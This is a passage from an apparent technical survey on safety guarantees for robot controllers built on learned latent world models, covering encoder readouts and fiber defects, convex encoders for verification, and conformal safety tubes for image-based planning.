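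| Average margin for model error | 0.195 | 0.345 |
| Median estimated fiber defect | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Encoders with a usable bound | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

Since h drops by 0.5 per meter, a defect of 0.803 means cart positions about 1.6 m apart can be indistinguishable in the latent. With the readout, that distance shrinks to about 6 cm. The defects of the two groups did not overlap.

The model error did not provide this warning sign. Its ranges overlapped widely between encoders with and without the readout, and its average was somewhat higher for those with it. Choosing the encoder with the most accurate latent model would, if anything, have favored the worse group. This is probably the most useful practical result in the paper, because world-model researchers usually report prediction error.

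The result that 29 of the 30 encoders with the readout had a usable bound depends on α, which was 4. At α = 1 only three of them had one, and at α = 8 all of them did, because the margin for model error shrinks as α grows. The defect does not depend on α, and without the readout no encoder had a usable bound at any setting that Mootz and colleagues tried. With the typical margins in the table, even a usable bound could cover at most about 1.25 m of the 2 m on each side of the center.

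Of the 60 controllers, 59 kept the cart on the track, so the table does not measure how safely they behaved. The controller that failed had a misleading barrier, which still had a value of 0.26 when the cart reached the end of the track.

Three factors may explain why the readout worked so well here, when adding safety labels to the world model's training did little for the maze robot. The cart's position is a number that changes at every step, while the block in the maze affected only a small share of the yes-or-no labels. The readout loss also had ten times the weight of the imitation loss. Finally, it is much easier to store one more quantity in a two-number latent trained on four clean state variables than in a latent trained on images.

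This ease is also the main limit of the experiment. The encoders received the true state and were trained using its rate of change and an expert with full information. A robot with a camera has none of these. Mootz and colleagues estimated the margins from recorded runs and present them as a way to diagnose an encoder, not to certify it. To estimate the defect, for example, they looked for visited states with nearly equal latents and very different safety, and searched numerically along the fibers. Either method can miss the worst case. They did not build a filter from the corrected barrier.

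The theory assumes that the encoder is a smooth function of the current state. It has not yet been extended to encoders with discrete latents or with a memory, so it doesn't cover Dreamer, whose latent includes a memory. The impossibility proof also assumes that one variable is perfectly hidden. A learned encoder will usually leak a little information about that variable, and nobody has worked out how much leakage is enough to recover it for a given duration and level of sensor noise.

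### Restricting the encoder

Another approach is to allow only encoders that are easy to reason about. In *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) use a network whose outputs are convex functions of its input, with some further restrictions on its layers, so the boundary of a convex region in the state space determines the boundary of its image in the latent space. To locate an obstacle in the latent space, they encode many sample points from it, draw the smallest convex shape around the results and enlarge it slightly. With high confidence, this shape contains the image of the whole obstacle. They criticize Lutkus and colleagues for lacking a comparably reliable way to mark out the latent region where their analysis applies.

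Reed and colleagues also allow a latent to have more than one possible next value, because states that map to the same latent can move to different latents. They learn a set of possible next latents, with a bound on the error. They then divide the latent space into cells and connect each cell to every cell the system might reach from it. If every path from a cell reaches the goal without touching an unsafe cell, every true state that maps to the starting cell also reaches the goal safely, with a confidence of at least 99.99% in their experiments.

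In the largest example, a neural network steers a robot with two position coordinates and 24 distance readings around obstacles to a goal. The method compressed these 26 numbers to two and verified about 48% of the latent space. Building the connections between cells took about an hour and 45 minutes. In a smaller example with six variables, the method verified the entire latent space without obstacles but only 47% of it after one was added. Part of this loss comes from compression, because some safe trajectories pass through the obstacle's image in the latent space and the method has to treat them as collisions.

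Reed and colleagues acknowledge that convexity limits what the encoder can represent. Their method also verifies an existing controller rather than designing one, and it assumes noise-free access to the full state. It does not help with encoders already trained without the convexity restriction, such as DINOv2.

### Guarantees from camera images

For ordinary image encoders, the available guarantees are statistical. In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) train a self-predicting world model on images and use conformal calibration to measure its prediction errors. Their planner surrounds each planned path with a tube wide enough to absorb these errors and keeps the whole tube out of the region that a classifier marks as unsafe. Their theorem guarantees that the real latents stay inside the tube for the whole plan with at least a chosen probability. To get this guarantee,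 they divide the permitted risk among the steps, so a 5% risk over 20 steps leaves 0.25% for each.

In simulation, two robot arms had to move a rope around an obstacle from 35 random starts. This planner avoided the obstacle in every run. A planner without constraints, combined with a latent filter like the one in the Skittles experiment, avoided it in 37% of runs. On a task with a height limit for a cube, this planner was safe in 94% of runs and the filtered planner in 0%. Both were safe in every run of a simpler arm task.

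The tube replaces the first margin, which covers model error. It offers no protection if safe and unsafe states share a latent, because the real latent can stay inside the tube while the true state is unsafe. Protection in that case depends on the classifier, which Nath and colleagues calibrate separately on labeled images so that it accepts only a small share of the unsafe ones. As in the maze, missing information would lead to more refusals, and the planner's choices may not resemble the calibration data. For example, a planner that looks for the shortest path past an obstacle tends to choose states that the classifier only just accepts.
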